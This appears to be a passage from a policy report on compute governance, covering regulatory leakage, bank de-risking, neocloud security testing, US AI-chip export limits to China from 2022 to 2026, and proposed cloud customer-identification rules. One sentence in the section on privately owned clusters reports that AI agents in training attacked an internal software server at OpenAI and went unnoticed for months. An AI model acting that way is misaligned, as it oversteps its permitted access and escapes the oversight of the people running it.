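Where moving is easy, firms have moved even when the rule cost them little. Electricity is the closest parallel to cloud computing, since a buyer can switch to a distant supplier without moving anything. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative caps emissions from power stations in several north-eastern US states. Compliance was cheap, but Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, found that coal generation fell in those states while gas generation rose in surrounding regions. Their earlier working paper, *Beneficial Leakage* (2015), gave a rough estimate that a quarter of the apparent reduction had leaked. But the gas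 plants were cleaner than the coal plants they replaced, so *r* was below one and the shift cut combined emissions by a further 1 per cent.

Investment also moves more readily than existing production. Chen and colleagues found a significant effect on investment across four studies, including some of China's pilot schemes, where permits cost only about $5 a tonne. But Koch and Basse Mama (2019), in *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?*, estimated an average effect near zero on German multinationals' foreign investment, with a large margin of error. If compute follows the same pattern, a rule will change where companies build new data centres more than it moves work out of existing ones. Because AI companies are adding capacity quickly, this could still shift a large share of total capacity within a few years.

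Some studies in Chen and colleagues' review conclude that size thresholds push resources towards smaller, more polluting firms that the system doesn't cover, which is displacement with *r* above one. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, however, companies cut emissions at uncovered sites as well as covered ones. A cloud company might likewise find it simpler to apply the same customer checks everywhere.

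### Bank de-risking

Anti-money-laundering rules are a closer model for customer checks. Under these rules, some banks refuse customers because it is cheaper than examining them, a practice banks call de-risking. *Understanding Bank De-Risking and its Effects on Financial Inclusion* describes banks in the United States, Britain and Australia closing the accounts of money-transfer businesses, foreign embassies, charities and other banks. The Congressional Research Service (2022) treats de-risking as an overreaction by the industry to the controls.

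For example, if a customer brought in $5,000 of profit a year and a proper check cost $8,000, the provider would lose money by checking, even if it were almost sure that the customer was honest. The prospect of a large fine gives the provider more reason to refuse the customer. In 2014 the US fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for breaking sanctions, and the bank had set aside $1.1 billion for legal costs.

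Many local banks have no account with the banks of their customers' foreign trading partners, so they rely on a large international bank, called a correspondent, to pass payments along. Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) found in *Broken Relationships* that many correspondents cut these ties after 2014. Of 91 local banks that completed a survey, 37 per cent said the main reason was that they brought their correspondents too little business to justify the cost of the checks, and 32 per cent named stricter enforcement. Only 3 per cent blamed weaker demand from their own customers.

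Borchert and colleagues compared exporters in towns where at least one bank branch had lost a correspondent bank with similar exporters in towns where none had yet. Their matched sample contained 23,751 firms in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. Firms in the affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the first year and 35.2 points less likely after four years. Their export revenue was 53 per cent lower after two years, and their workforce was 11.8 per cent smaller after four. One of the two statistical methods showed small differences between the groups before the banks withdrew, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

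Other correspondent banks filled only part of the gap, through longer and more expensive chains of intermediaries. Longer chains put more firms between the bank that makes a payment and the person who ordered it, which works against a policy meant to identify that person. Similarly, a customer refused by a large cloud provider might end up buying from a reseller of a reseller.

Low profits and worries about reputation also contributed to de-risking, and worldwide payments through correspondent banks kept growing even as the number of correspondent relationships fell. Borchert and colleagues measured the harm to lawful exporters, not how much dirty money moved to less careful banks, so their study is good evidence that refusals can harm lawful businesses but gives no estimate of *L* or *r* for criminals. De Koker and Casanovas (2024), in *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services*,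 advise regulators who want fewer refusals to avoid strengthening the pressures that lead banks to do more than the law requires.

### Whether uncovered compute providers are less safe

The worked example assumed that *r* was three, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure for compute. The figure also depends on the purpose of the rule. The new provider's security matters most if the aim is to prevent model theft, but if the aim is to deny chips to a foreign army, it matters much less than whether the provider checks who its customers are. An uncovered provider may also be large and well run, because a rule can miss a company simply because of where it operates.

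The best evidence on security comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip and data-centre markets. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the firm's tests of 32 clusters from 25 "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, between April and July 2026. Several providers failed to isolate their customers from one another. On one cluster, the testers could see 532 machine names and other endpoints, including those of other customers. Another provider's monitoring system exposed usage data from every customer, including banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. In the worst case, the testers used publicly known flaws, some more than three years old, to show that one customer could run code on another's machines.

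These are individual cases, so they don't give a failure rate, and the providers that supplied clusters may differ from those that didn't. One provider blamed a fault on its rush to get the machines ready for the test. The providers fixed the problems, or confirmed they were fixing them, within the 90 days SemiAnalysis allowed.

The largest clouds do better on security than neoclouds, but not in every respect. Microsoft's Azure passed four checks for up-to-date software, all of which one low-rated provider failed, but Azure was also running an outdated chip driver in the environments that SemiAnalysis tested. Google and Microsoft pay outsiders six-figure sums for finding the most serious flaws. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together AI, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws at all.

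SemiAnalysis also publishes general ratings of GPU clouds, and larger companies don't always rank higher. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reports that the first edition placed Amazon and Google below several much smaller companies. The ratings cover performance and support as well as security, so Google's lower rating doesn't show that it was less secure. Massed Compute and SaladCloud, at the bottom, lacked even the standard certificates, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which show that an outside auditor has examined a company's security practices.

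Some of the low-rated companies had a problem typical of GPU marketplaces, which rent out other firms' chips: the chips' owners had no SOC 2 certificate either. A marketplace's own precautions can't fully protect a customer whose work runs in another company's building. The second edition of SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* placed 37 of 85 providers in the four tiers it directly recommends, including two marketplaces, Shadeform and Prime Intellect, in the lowest of the four.

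Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) count 209 providers in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* and rate 84 of them, which they say cover 95 per cent of the market by volume. That is good coverage for an ordinary buyer, but it is less helpful for studying displacement, because a customer trying to avoid attention might well choose one of the 125 unrated providers.

The risk of theft also depends on the customer's own precautions. According to Nanos and colleagues, leading AI developers that rent from neoclouds take whole machines and generally give the operator only read access to their systems. Moving from Amazon to a neocloud may therefore raise the risk less for such a developer than for a start-up that relies on the provider for everything.

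There is hardly any comparable evidence for privately owned clusters, because outsiders can't rent time on them to test them. Money and expertise don't guarantee good security, as OpenAI found in 2026. Nanos and colleagues report that AI agents in training first attacked an internal software server in May, and that the company discovered the activity only in July. One incident at one developer is weak evidence about the hundreds of other companies that run their own chips. The loss of oversight is clearer, because no separate provider keeps records of what these companies do.

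There is even less evidence on customer checks. Heim and colleagues list CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda alongside Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that collect information about customers' organisations and staff. Companies can collect this information without verifying it, and there appears to be no independent comparison of how strictly large clouds, small clouds and marketplaces verify it. Researchers could make one by using incomplete documents to try to rent chips from a sample of providers, and recording which providers asked for more.

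## Performance limits on chips sold to China, 2022 to 2026

American limits on AI chips for China have been in force since October 2022, long enough to show how firms redesign products and switch suppliers in response to a partial rule. The United States rewrote the limits in October 2023 and January 2026. Each version defined the restricted chips differently but left Chinese companies something useful to buy. Since 2025 the Chinese government has also restricted what these companies may buy, which makes the effect of the American rules much harder to isolate.

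### Processing power and interconnect speed in 2022

The first rule required a licence to send China any chip that reached two thresholds, and BIS said it would refuse most applications. The threshold for processing power was 4,800 on the measure that TPP later replaced. BIS explained that a chip could reach it with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The other threshold was 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) for interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, counting both directions.

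These numbers closely fit Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its interconnect runs at exactly 600 GB/s. In a large training run, chips with slow links spend part of their time waiting for each other's results.

But the rule covered only chips that reached both the processing-power and interconnect thresholds, so Nvidia had to lower only one of them. In late 2022 it began selling China the A800, an A100 with its interconnect slowed to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's interconnect cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. Neither chip lost any of the processing power that matters for AI. The H800 still scored about 15,800, more than three times the processing-power threshold, and Nvidia could legally have sold a more powerful chip because the rule set no limit on processing power for chips with a slow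 interconnect.

The best public evidence of how the slower links affected a developer comes from DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and used 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if all the chips ran continuously. V3, released in December 2024, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks. DeepSeek's engineers avoided a common technique that splits each calculation across several chips, because it depends heavily on the links Nvidia had slowed. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to move data.

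DeepSeek therefore had to use engineering time and perhaps 15 per cent of each chip's processing units to work around the restriction, though it would have needed some of those units for communication anyway. A less skilled team might have lost more. Still, a year after BIS decided that the H800 should not have been on sale, DeepSeek trained a leading model on chips it had been able to buy legally.

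### Performance density in 2023

BIS learned during the first year that some chips the rule didn't cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it did. Under the October 2023 rule, any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more therefore needed a licence for China, whatever its interconnect speed. This ended sales of the A800 and H800. BIS told one commenter that it had kept the interconnect test, but the revised definition doesn't contain one, and the law firm Baker McKenzie also describes the test as removed.

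A company can get around a limit on the power of each chip by selling smaller chips and letting the customer buy more of them. BIS tried to prevent this with a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Suppose a company splits a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 600 square millimetres into three equal chips. Each has a TPP of 1,600, but the density is still 8. The rule also restricts chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their density is at least 5.92, so all three would need a licence. To avoid the density limit, the company would have to make chips that do less work per square millimetre of silicon, which raises the cost of a given amount of computing.

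BIS added an intermediate band for less powerful data-centre chips. It covers chips with:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A seller could ship these chips to China without a licence if it notified BIS and BIS raised no objection within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800, and sellers could use the same notification procedure for those above that threshold. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, noted that the press already expected updates to the rules at least once a year.

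Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, is just under these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 2.9, against a limit of 3.2. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification.

| Chip | What Nvidia reduced | What the buyer kept |
|---|---|---|
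| A800 | Interconnect, from 600 to 400 GB/s | The A100's full TPP of 4,992 |
| H800 | Interconnect, from 900 to 400 GB/s | The H100's full TPP of about 15,800 |
| H20 | TPP, from about 15,800 to 2,368 | The H100's 900 GB/s interconnect, and faster memory (4,000 GB/s against 3,350) |
| H200 | Nothing | A TPP of about 15,800 and memory at 4,800 GB/s |

The H20 had 85 per cent less processing power than the H100, which made it a poor chip for training models, but it was much better at running them once trained. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The 2023 rule did not limit memory speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100 has.

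This also explains why press comparisons of the H20 and H200 differ so widely. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes the H200 as roughly six times as powerful as the H20, while The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* puts it at roughly twice the H20's performance. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP but only 1.2 times its memory speed, so its advantage depends on the task. As developers moved more of their computing from training to inference, a limit on TPP alone restricted less of what they wanted to do.

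### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and Nvidia then agreed to pay it 15 per cent of its revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. BIS did not change its published thresholds either time, so Chinese companies that relied on the H20 learned that US officials could cut off their supply by sending a letter.

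Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying the chip, citing security concerns. By August Nvidia had halted production, and The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* put the number of idle chips at about 700,000. Nvidia's H20 revenue was only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). Its total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, according to its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

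### The rule of 15 January 2026

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect the next month in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule limits chips to a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both limits. So does AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s.

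Chips below the 2022 or 2023 thresholds could usually be sold to China without a licence. A chip below the 2026 limits still needs one if its TPP is 4,800 or more, but BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of refusing by default. The seller also has to accept many conditions.

The new treatment applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America before sending them to China. On the day the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on advanced chips that pass through the United States. Baker McKenzie (2026) reads the two measures together as a way to collect the 25 per cent of revenue that Trump had said the government would receive.

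The seller must also show that its sales of a product to China and Macau won't exceed 50 per cent of its American sales of the same product, measured by aggregate TPP since the product's US launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could sell up to 500,000 to China. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have a cap of zero. The cap is cumulative, so it doesn't shrink when American customers move to a newer chip. It applies to each product separately and doesn't limit the total computing power that China may buy.

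Another condition is that the exports must not delay any American customer's order for the seller's advanced chips, or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. This may be hard to meet. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation of chips, which uses the same TSMC 4-nanometre technology as the newer Blackwell generation, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by Asianet Newsable. Nvidia could sell existing stock without difficulty, but Reuters reported that it had also told Chinese clients it would add production capacity for the H200. The added production could easily compete with Blackwell chips for capacity at TSMC.

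For every shipment, an independent laboratory must test samples in the United States and check their processing power, memory and interconnect speed against the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. In 2022, BIS accepted the highest figures in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

The last set of conditions concerns remote users. The Chinese buyer must describe how it will verify its customers and keep military users off the chips. The seller must give BIS a list of expected cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries, including foreign subsidiaries of companies based there. Unless BIS agrees, a buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application. Researchers had proposed these customer checks for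 cloud providers, but the provider here is a Chinese company under Chinese law. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by methods it considers appropriate. A customer list in Shenzhen is much harder to confirm than the laboratory tests, which are done in America and are fairly easy to check.

BIS still refuses by default to license sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, might get a licence to install H200s in Beijing but probably not in its own data centre in Malaysia, where American officials could inspect them more easily. The policy makes more sense if its aim is to stop Chinese companies from adding their own computing power abroad to the capacity they rent there.

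### Licensed sales and Beijing's limits

According to Reuters, Nvidia initially planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026 if Beijing agreed. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Beijing was much slower to agree, and in August Nvidia was still telling investors to assume no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China for the next quarter.

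Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2 per cent of its revenue, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Some articles attribute the whole amount to the H200, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no figure for that chip alone.

Far more chips had left the United States than had reached Chinese data centres. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, according to two unnamed people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stock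 as sold, it had recorded the sales in other quarters, or the estimate is too high.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, without giving a reason. Dilin Wu, an analyst quoted by CBS News, thought the company wanted to reassure American regulators, who were scrutinising its business in China. Jacob Feldgoise, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, stressed Beijing's part, saying that China had largely refused the deliveries even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales had not resumed by early December, when Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. The January rule remained in force, but Congress was preparing to add tighter limits to a defence bill.

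Beijing has used its control over imports to create demand for Chinese chips. In late 2025, officials considered making companies buy a set proportion of domestic chips with every H200, according to Reuters. The Information, as cited by CNA, reported that by July 2026 officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese processors first for inference. This division makes sense if Chinese chips are good enough to run models but not yet to train the best ones.

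Chinese companies also returned to less powerful Nvidia products that need no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to CNA. A card that isn't designed or marketed for data centres can have a TPP of just under 4,800 without its seller having to notify BIS. Three million cards below that limit would have, at most, the combined TPP of about 900,000 H100s. Graphics cards also usually lack the fast links that large training runs need. Even so, the orders resemble the workaround that BIS tried to prevent with performance density.

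### Huawei, SMIC and the bottlenecks

The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* judged in December 2025 that the Ascend 910C was behind Nvidia's chips but increasingly usable for training and inference. Cambricon and Moore Threads also sell AI chips, and Alibaba and Baidu have designed their own.

These companies have more trouble making enough chips than designing them. Huawei depends mainly on SMIC, which is far smaller than TSMC and can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC therefore prints fine circuits with older equipment in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips. The supply of high-bandwidth memory also limits production. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024.

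Huawei doesn't publish its output, so outsiders estimate it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, they would have equalled only 4 per cent of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei has probably increased production since. But there are reportedly three times as many H200s stored in Hong Kong as the Ascend chips in his estimate. If both figures are roughly right, Beijing was keeping out more computing power than Huawei could make in 2025.

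### Whether the controls caused the substitution

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive for almost all of this period, has long argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. In his view, customers who can't buy from Nvidia help fund Huawei's next chip, and their programmers learn to write software for Huawei's chips. According to Tom's Hardware, some officials in Washington similarly concluded that H200 sales could slow China's push for independence while the United States kept its best chips to itself. Kessler defended the January rule by saying the sales would strengthen America's "technology ecosystem". BIS had already accepted part of the argument in 2023, when a commenter said the controls had given Chinese suppliers a significant boost. BIS replied that the controls might give Chinese firms a chance to fill gaps in the market, and that it had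 therefore targeted products China could not yet make.

China's falling share of Nvidia's revenue is weaker evidence for this view than it first appears. The share, which includes Hong Kong, fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to 13 per cent in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable. But Nvidia's sales there rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion over the same period, and the share fell because sales elsewhere grew faster. Nvidia's Chinese revenue dropped sharply only in 2025 and 2026, when both governments were blocking sales.

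Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House technology official, draws the opposite conclusion and wants the controls to stay. He forecast in December 2025 that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia would grow much faster. On this view, China would have built its own chip industry even without the controls, which limit how much computing power it has in the meantime. China set up a national fund for chipmaking in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the first American limits on AI chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Prices also suggest that the controls restrict supply. By October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about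 $900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, roughly three times as much as a year earlier, although Beijing's import limits must explain part of the increase.

Beijing's refusal of the H20 and then the H200 supports McGuire's side, since a government that wanted domestic chips only because it couldn't get American ones would have let these in. Huang's supporters can reply that the controls made Beijing stop trusting American supply, and that the reversals over the H20 in 2025 confirmed its fears. Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. The H200 policy might have partly tested this by showing whether Chinese firms bought fewer Ascend chips once they could get better American ones, but Beijing blocked most of the imports.

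The two sides disagree less about the present than their rhetoric suggests, because the controls may well have made Chinese chipmaking grow faster while leaving China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have had. China accounted for 21.5 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2022. If it were still buying that share of Nvidia's output, the production McGuire expects from Huawei in 2026 would replace less than a fifth of those purchases. The comparison is rough, because revenue includes gaming chips and McGuire's figure is a forecast, but Huawei's output would have to be several times larger to close the gap.

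The choice between the two policies then depends largely on how soon computing power will matter most. If the next few years of AI development are decisive, a large shortage now is worth a stronger Huawei later. Over twenty years, a competitor that no longer needs American chips could harm the United States more than the shortage helped it, partly because the United States could no longer impose such controls.

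## US plans to make cloud providers identify customers and report large training runs

Despite the limits on chip sales to China, a foreign company could still rent the same chips from an American cloud provider, and American providers had no general duty to identify their customers. Between 2023 and 2025 the federal government and California tried to change this, but none of their measures is in force. The Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models. A presidential order required owners of very large computing clusters to report them, and a California bill would have made cluster operators check their biggest customers.

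*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the rule that the Commerce Department's BIS proposed on 29 January 2024, combined two presidential orders with different aims. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, to counter foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can trace them. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, called for reports on foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with such attacks.

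### Who and what the proposal covered

The rule would have applied to every American seller of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), however small, including American firms that resell other providers' capacity and foreign branches of American companies. Foreign subsidiaries would not have counted as American providers. The rule would have covered foreign resellers indirectly, by requiring American providers to ensure that those resellers ran the same identity checks. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix a problem would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

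BIS defined IaaS as a product that offers processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources, on which the customer can run software that is "not predefined". A rented server with eight H100s fits this definition, but so does a virtual server that costs a few dollars a month or is offered as a free trial. BIS said the definition also covered content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to readers, and proxy services, which pass on a user's internet traffic.

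The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centres and domain registries, replied that customers can't run their own software on such services, so BIS's examples contradicted its definition. It also feared that a loose reading of "not predefined" would cover blogging platforms and cloud storage. The complaint about the examples is fair, but the rule is broad because Trump's order was aimed at hackers, who may need only one cheap server. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, so a rule aimed only at such training could have left out nearly all of the hosting industry.

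### Identity checks

Each provider would have had to write a customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect the customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the customer's identity. The same would apply to any foreign "beneficial owner", meaning a person who controls the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. Providers could have chosen their own methods, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about the customer's identity. BIS dropped the idea of checking national identification numbers because commenters had found it too burdensome. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify their programmes to the Commerce Department every year.

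American customers were exempt from verification only once the provider had established that they were American. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that a cautious provider would therefore have to check everyone. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) partly supports this reading, since it requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person. The text is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and proposals.

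The Commerce Department could also have ordered providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a named foreign person, or for a whole country that was a significant source of attacks through American clouds. An order would have lasted up to a year unless renewed. Providers would have had 180 days to comply, so the order might have had full effect for only about half of its first year.

### Reportable training runs and exemptions

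A provider would have had 15 days to report any transaction that resulted, or could result, in a foreign person training a large AI model whose abilities could help with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and give the training run's estimated number of operations, its dates and the type of chip used. It would also describe how the customer protected the model's weights and list any thefts of weights or code in the previous four years. A provider could work out the customer's identity and the details of the run from its own records, but it would have to ask the customer about security.

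Examples in AGORA's text show how far the duty extended. An American company that invested in a foreign start-up partly with cloud credits would have to report if it had reason to believe the start-up would use them for such a model. A company would also have to report if it agreed to train a smaller model and realised halfway through that the result would be more capable than planned.

The proposal set no computing threshold for large models. BIS intended to set the technical conditions in later "interpretive rules", which would be easier to update as technology changed and efficiency improved. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that BIS would be setting binding obligations without asking for public comment. In the meantime, Executive Order 14110 provisionally defined a large model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak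 speed of 10^20 operations a second.

Providers could have avoided the identity checks by running an approved programme to detect and stop abuse, such as one that flagged suspicious documents or unusual account activity. Commerce would have considered whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with the police and shared its methods with other companies. No exemption covered the training reports, so an exempt provider could have left most customers unchecked but would still have had to identify any foreign customer that trained a very large model. BIS refused to exempt small companies as a group, arguing that attackers could use even a small provider to damage a wider network.

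### The estimated cost

BIS expected the rule to affect between 25 and 1,837 companies and to cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. The range is so wide largely because BIS didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. For its upper estimate, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers to its list of 25 main providers, though it admitted that most of the resellers probably wouldn't be affected.

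BIS estimated that each identity check would cost $39, for 20 minutes of a manager's time. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a bank's review of a corporate client is more thorough than anything BIS proposed, and the survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews.

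The assumed number of checks is harder to defend. BIS assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed a check. Even at BIS's price, a provider that opened a million such accounts would spend $39 million on checks. The estimate also counted only the work of complying, not any customers the companies might lose.

BIS said it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had concluded in 2023 that such identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers, and the industry groups repeatedly cited its report.

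### Egan and Heim's narrower scheme

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed a much smaller scheme, with thorough checks on the few customers able to train a leading model.

| | Commerce proposal | Egan and Heim |
|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | All foreign customers | Customers at or near a compute threshold |
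| American customers | Exempt once shown to be American | Included |
| Threshold | None for identity checks; to be set later for training reports | About the compute behind GPT-4 or Claude 2, with regular reviews |
| Information collected | Identity, owners, payment and contact details | Identity and owners, plus directors, managers and the purpose of the work |
| Reports to government | Every covered foreign training run | Customers that match a "high-risk" profile |

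Under this scheme, a provider would track each customer's total compute use from its billing records. Egan and Heim suggested warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers would be either far below the threshold or clearly above it. Orders of that size also usually go through a sales team, so the provider would already know something about the buyer. They estimated that only a handful of models would have qualified in 2023. Many more developers reach GPT-4's level today, so the scheme depends on regular reviews.

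The high threshold keeps the scheme cheap, but it would miss a hacker on a small server and, as Egan and Heim acknowledge, small specialised models that could help with biological or chemical weapons. They left the running of finished models for later work. They suggested combining their plan with Trump's order, so that providers would check all IaaS customers lightly and only the largest thoroughly. The Commerce proposal let providers adjust their checks to the risk but had no separate tier for customers with frontier-scale compute.

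### Would customers have moved abroad?

Commenters had warned since 2021 that foreign customers would respond by moving to foreign clouds. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, thought the European Union was the market most at risk, because European governments were already promoting local providers and regulators there distrusted American access to data. He added that Chinese cloud companies were selling below cost in emerging markets. Egan and Heim made a milder version of this point about their own scheme, writing that customers who care most about privacy might choose countries with lighter rules if the United States acted alone.

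None of them estimated how many customers would leave, and nobody could observe it because the rule never took effect. The cost of the checks gives some indication. A customer who pays $10 a month brings in $120 a year, so even a $39 check would use up about a third of the first year's revenue, and a $4,500 check would far exceed it. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed on 16-bit numbers. That would cost $140 million at $2 an hour, and a $4,500 check would add 0.003 per cent.

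Large customers also have fewer alternatives. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a developer that wanted 50,000 chips would have found few foreign providers able to supply them, while someone who wanted to host a website could choose among thousands. The claim is therefore most convincing for the small customers who matter least to AI policy. It is a better argument against the breadth of the Commerce proposal than against identity checks on frontier developers.

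Privacy is another reason for customers to leave. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also argued on civil-liberties grounds that the government should not require people "to get a license to use the Internet". It pointed out that proxy services protect ordinary users, some of whom would give them up if they had to prove their identity. A European company might object to having its owners' details in files that American officials could inspect, whatever the check cost.

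It is uncertain how many customers would act on such objections. European customers have worried for years about American surveillance, and a European court struck down the main agreement on transatlantic data transfers in 2020. Yet Synergy Research Group found that European providers had only about 15 per cent of their home market in 2025, much the same as in 2022. This suggests that privacy concerns alone don't make most customers switch providers, although a new American rule might have persuaded some to do so.

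Voci argued that hackers would defeat the checks with false documents or stolen American accounts. In that case, the rule might have driven away honest customers while the hackers stayed. If the checks had worked, some hackers would have moved to foreign providers, which by Voci's account generally don't verify identity. Police would then have found them harder to trace through company records, but the move could have helped American intelligence agencies, which have much more freedom to monitor foreign servers than domestic ones.

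As a compromise, Voci preferred to check only customers from "countries of concern", or at least to exempt those from allies and major trading partners. This would have removed most of the commercial cost in Europe. But providers would still have had to establish each customer's country, and Voci himself said that hackers working for hostile states often pass as Americans.

### Status in December 2026

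The proposal appears never to have become law. AGORA lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy of the text from March 2025, and there is no sign that Commerce has issued a final version since. The section on AI training lost its main legal basis in January 2025, when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still finalise the identity check requirements. Meanwhile, the government has added customer checks to its export rules for AI chips, which bind far fewer companies than the 2024 proposal would have.

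### Reporting large clusters

Executive Order 14110 also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to tell the government where it was and how powerful it was, whether or not they rented it out. This covered companies that train models in their own data centres, such as Google, which a rule on cloud customers would miss. The order provisionally defined such a cluster as a set of machines in one data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second.

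The order did not specify how large the numbers in those operations were. Since an H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, the threshold could mean either of two quantities:

10^20 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s at 16 bits

10^20 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 50,500 H100s at 8 bits

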